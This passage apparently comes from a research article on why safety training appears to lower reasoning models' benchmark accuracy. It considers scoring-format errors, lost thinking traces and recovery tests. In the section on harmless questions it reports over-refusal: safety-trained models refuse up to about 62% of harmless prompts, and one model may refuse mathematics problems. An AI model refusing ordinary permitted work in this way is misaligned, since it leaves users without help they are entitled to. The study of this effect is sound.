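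The token limit may not be the only cause, however. On MATH500, s1.1-7B scored 81.4% with a limit of 5,000 tokens, and Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 80.8% for the same model with a limit of 32,768. The shorter limit therefore doesn't seem to have lowered the model's score in competition mathematics, and MMLU-Pro's multiple-choice questions probably don't need longer traces. The answer format may also have been a problem.

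Whatever the cause, the low starting score on MMLU-Pro limited how far accuracy could fall on that benchmark. After training on DirectRefusal, average accuracy fell by 39 points across all four benchmarks, but by 47 points without MMLU-Pro. The benefit of rewriting STAR-1 was also larger without MMLU-Pro, at 5.7 points instead of 3.4.

### Answers the scoring program cannot read

The same study contains a clearer sign of trouble with formats. Xie and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved only 19.2% of the MATH500 problems, whereas Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 77.1%. The model is the same, so the difference of about 58 points must come from the prompt, the scoring program or some other test setting. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that chat models do worse without their usual chat template. They also advise against exact-match scoring, which can reject a correct answer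 written another way.

Safety training can change how a model writes, and this can distort the measured loss. A reasoning model that stops thinking at length may start to write like a chat model. If chat models' answers are scored incorrectly, the test would then show a large loss of accuracy when only the style had changed. A format problem that affected both models equally would have little effect on the comparison.

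*Safety Tax* may have a similar problem. Huang and colleagues measured 65.2% on MATH500 for the 32-billion-parameter chat model from which s1.1-32B was made. That is 12 points below what Hochlehnert and colleagues found for the 7-billion-parameter model in the same family, although the larger model should do better. Huang and colleagues used the same evaluation software as Xie and colleagues, LM Evaluation Harness. If the test undercounted the chat model's correct answers, it may also have undercounted those of the model trained on DirectRefusal, whose true score could be well above 48.8%.

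Scores below the level of guessing are another sign that the measured loss is not all lost reasoning ability. After training on R1-ACT, s1.1-7B scored 4.3% on MMLU-Pro, where a model that picked a letter at random for every question would score about 10%. The test has 12,032 questions, so chance does not explain the gap. If the model's readable answers were at least as accurate as guesses, at most 43% of its responses contained a readable answer, and the other 57% or more were blank, cut off, refusals or in the wrong form.

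The model may have learned to leave answers blank because the refusals in the R1-ACT data have empty answers after the thinking trace. This can't be the whole explanation, because the refusals in the rewritten version also had empty answers, and the model trained on that version scored 18.9%.

Regrading a model's stored responses shows how much of its measured loss comes from formatting. Regrading recovered 6 points for the chat model immunized with TAR, a small part of that model's loss. No such figure exists for the reasoning models in *Safety Tax* or in the study by Xie and colleagues.

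### Refusals of harmless questions

Safety training often makes a model refuse harmless requests, but this over-refusal varies greatly with the test and the model. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) applied six kinds of safety training to four reasoning models and gave them 2,885 harmless prompts. Qwen3-8B refused 6.0% of these before training and between 28.0% and 45.5% afterward. ThinkSafe raised the rate to 44.6%, although its developers had found little over-refusal on XSTest. Training sometimes lowered the rate, as when STAR-1 reduced it from 44.9% to 14.8% on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. However, that model also complied with far more harmful requests after the training.

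A model can refuse harmless questions that sound alarming and still answer mathematics problems. When Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on DirectRefusal, its refusal rate on harmless XSTest requests rose from 1.2% to 61.6%, but its MATH500 score fell only from 88.9% to 88.1%. For Qwen3-4B, the refusal rate rose from 0.8% to 32.0% and the MATH500 score barely changed.

Results in *R1-ACT* agree with this. R1-7B complied with 66.8% of harmless requests after training on 1,000 STAR-1 examples, compared with 98.4% after training on 1,000 SafeChain examples. Both versions scored 85.1% on GSM8K, and the one that refused more scored slightly higher on MATH500, AIME 2024 and HumanEval.

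A model that rarely refuses harmless requests can still do badly at mathematics. In the experiments by Xie and colleagues, s1.1-7B answered 81.2% of harmless XSTest requests after training on R1-ACT, but about 49% after training on STAR-1 or DirectRefusal. Yet it scored 20.0% on MATH500 with R1-ACT and 54.3% with STAR-1. XSTest is therefore a poor substitute for reading the model's responses to the mathematics problems.

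DirectRefusal may have made s1.1-7B refuse mathematics problems. Xie and colleagues read the trained models' responses to XSTest and found that those responses relied heavily on sentences from the training data, such as "I should not answer this question". They suggest that this reuse also explains why the models' MATH500 responses shared so few words with the original model's. But they do not report how many MATH500 responses were refusals. These would be easy to count, since a text search would find most copies of DirectRefusal's fixed sentence.

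Researchers could use classifiers to detect more varied refusals. Ri and colleagues ran four on each answer and, where they needed a yes-or-no label, counted the answer as a refusal if at least three classified it as one. Classifiers designed for safety tests might miss a refusal to do algebra, so researchers should check a sample by hand.

### When the thinking disappears

Fine-tuning can also stop a reasoning model from thinking at length, even when it isn't being trained to refuse. In November 2026, Cao and colleagues reported an experiment on the reasoning model R1-8B, separate from their main tests on chat models. They used LoRA to train it on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, Dolly or Code-Alpaca, which contain ordinary instructions with direct answers, and used three seeds for each dataset.

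Before this training, the model completed a thinking trace and went on to an answer for 249 of 288 harmful requests, or 86%. Afterwards, it completed a trace in at most 50 of 676 answers, or 7%, and in eight of the nine runs it did so in 17 or fewer. Responses were limited to 1,024 tokens, so a long trace would also have counted as incomplete. But Cao and colleagues describe the new responses as direct answers, which means the model had mostly stopped thinking.

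Short-answer data alone can therefore stop a model from thinking at length. The experiment did not measure mathematics accuracy, and its learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ was 20 times the rate Lee and colleagues used with LoRA, so a lower rate might do less damage. Still, the same effect probably explains why LiveCodeBench accuracy fell when Jiang and colleagues trained R1-7B and R1-8B on GPT-3.5's answers, which had no thinking traces.

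Training on a customer's short answers could stop the model from thinking in the same way, which is another reason to compare defended and undefended runs on the same data.

The accuracy a model loses when it stops thinking depends on how hard the problems are. Comparing s1.1-7B with its parent chat model gives a rough estimate of this loss, since the parent has much the same knowledge but doesn't produce long reasoning traces. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured a difference of 3.7 points on MATH500, 6.7 on AIME 2024 and 13.7 on AIME 2025.

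s1.1-7B lost 71 points on MATH500 after DirectRefusal was applied. As with s1.1-32B, a return to the parent model's way of answering cannot explain most of this loss. The rest must come from refusals, unreadable answers, answers with no working, or weaker mathematics.

Safety training doesn't always shorten reasoning much. *Beyond Safe Answers* (2026) introduces SaLT-DPO, which applies preference training separately to segments of a model's response. This training shortened the average trace on MATH500 by 2%, from 3,664 tokens to 3,594. GPT-4o also rated the quality of the reasoning slightly higher afterwards, at 7.05 rather than 6.24. The average rules out a general collapse in length like the one in R1-8B, although traces could still have been very short on a few problems. Xie and colleagues don't report trace lengths, which would have been easy to measure.

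### Would the accuracy come back?

Prompting a model to think should restore its accuracy if safety training only changed how it begins its response, but should not help much if the training damaged the weights it uses for mathematics. None of the studies above ran this test on a model that had lost accuracy.

Earlier findings give reason to expect at least a partial recovery. Cao and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning often left an ability in place but changed when the model used it. The opening of a trace also strongly influences what follows. When Ri and colleagues cut thinking traces off after the first 20% and had the model write several final answers from the same beginning, the answers nearly always agreed on whether to refuse. When Jeung and colleagues inserted a safety sentence at the start of each of R1-8B's traces, the model's MATH500 accuracy fell by about 10 points with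 no change to its weights.

Researchers could test the model trained on DirectRefusal by starting each of its traces with a phrase in the original model's style, such as "Okay, let me work through this problem", and letting it continue. The phrase should contain no part of the solution. If accuracy on MATH500 returned to about 90%, the safety training would have changed the model's habits but left its reasoning ability intact.

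Several attempts at each problem would provide a second test of whether reasoning ability was lost. A model that refuses a problem seven times and solves it correctly three times can still do the mathematics, even though its average score on that problem is 30%. Lee and colleagues collected eight attempts per problem but report only the averages.

Brief retraining would be harder to interpret. The s1.1 models learned to reason from about 1,000 worked examples, so if another 1,000 restored the lost accuracy, the models might have learned the skill again. Recovery after 20 or 50 examples would be better evidence that the ability had survived, particularly if the same examples barely improved the original chat model's accuracy.
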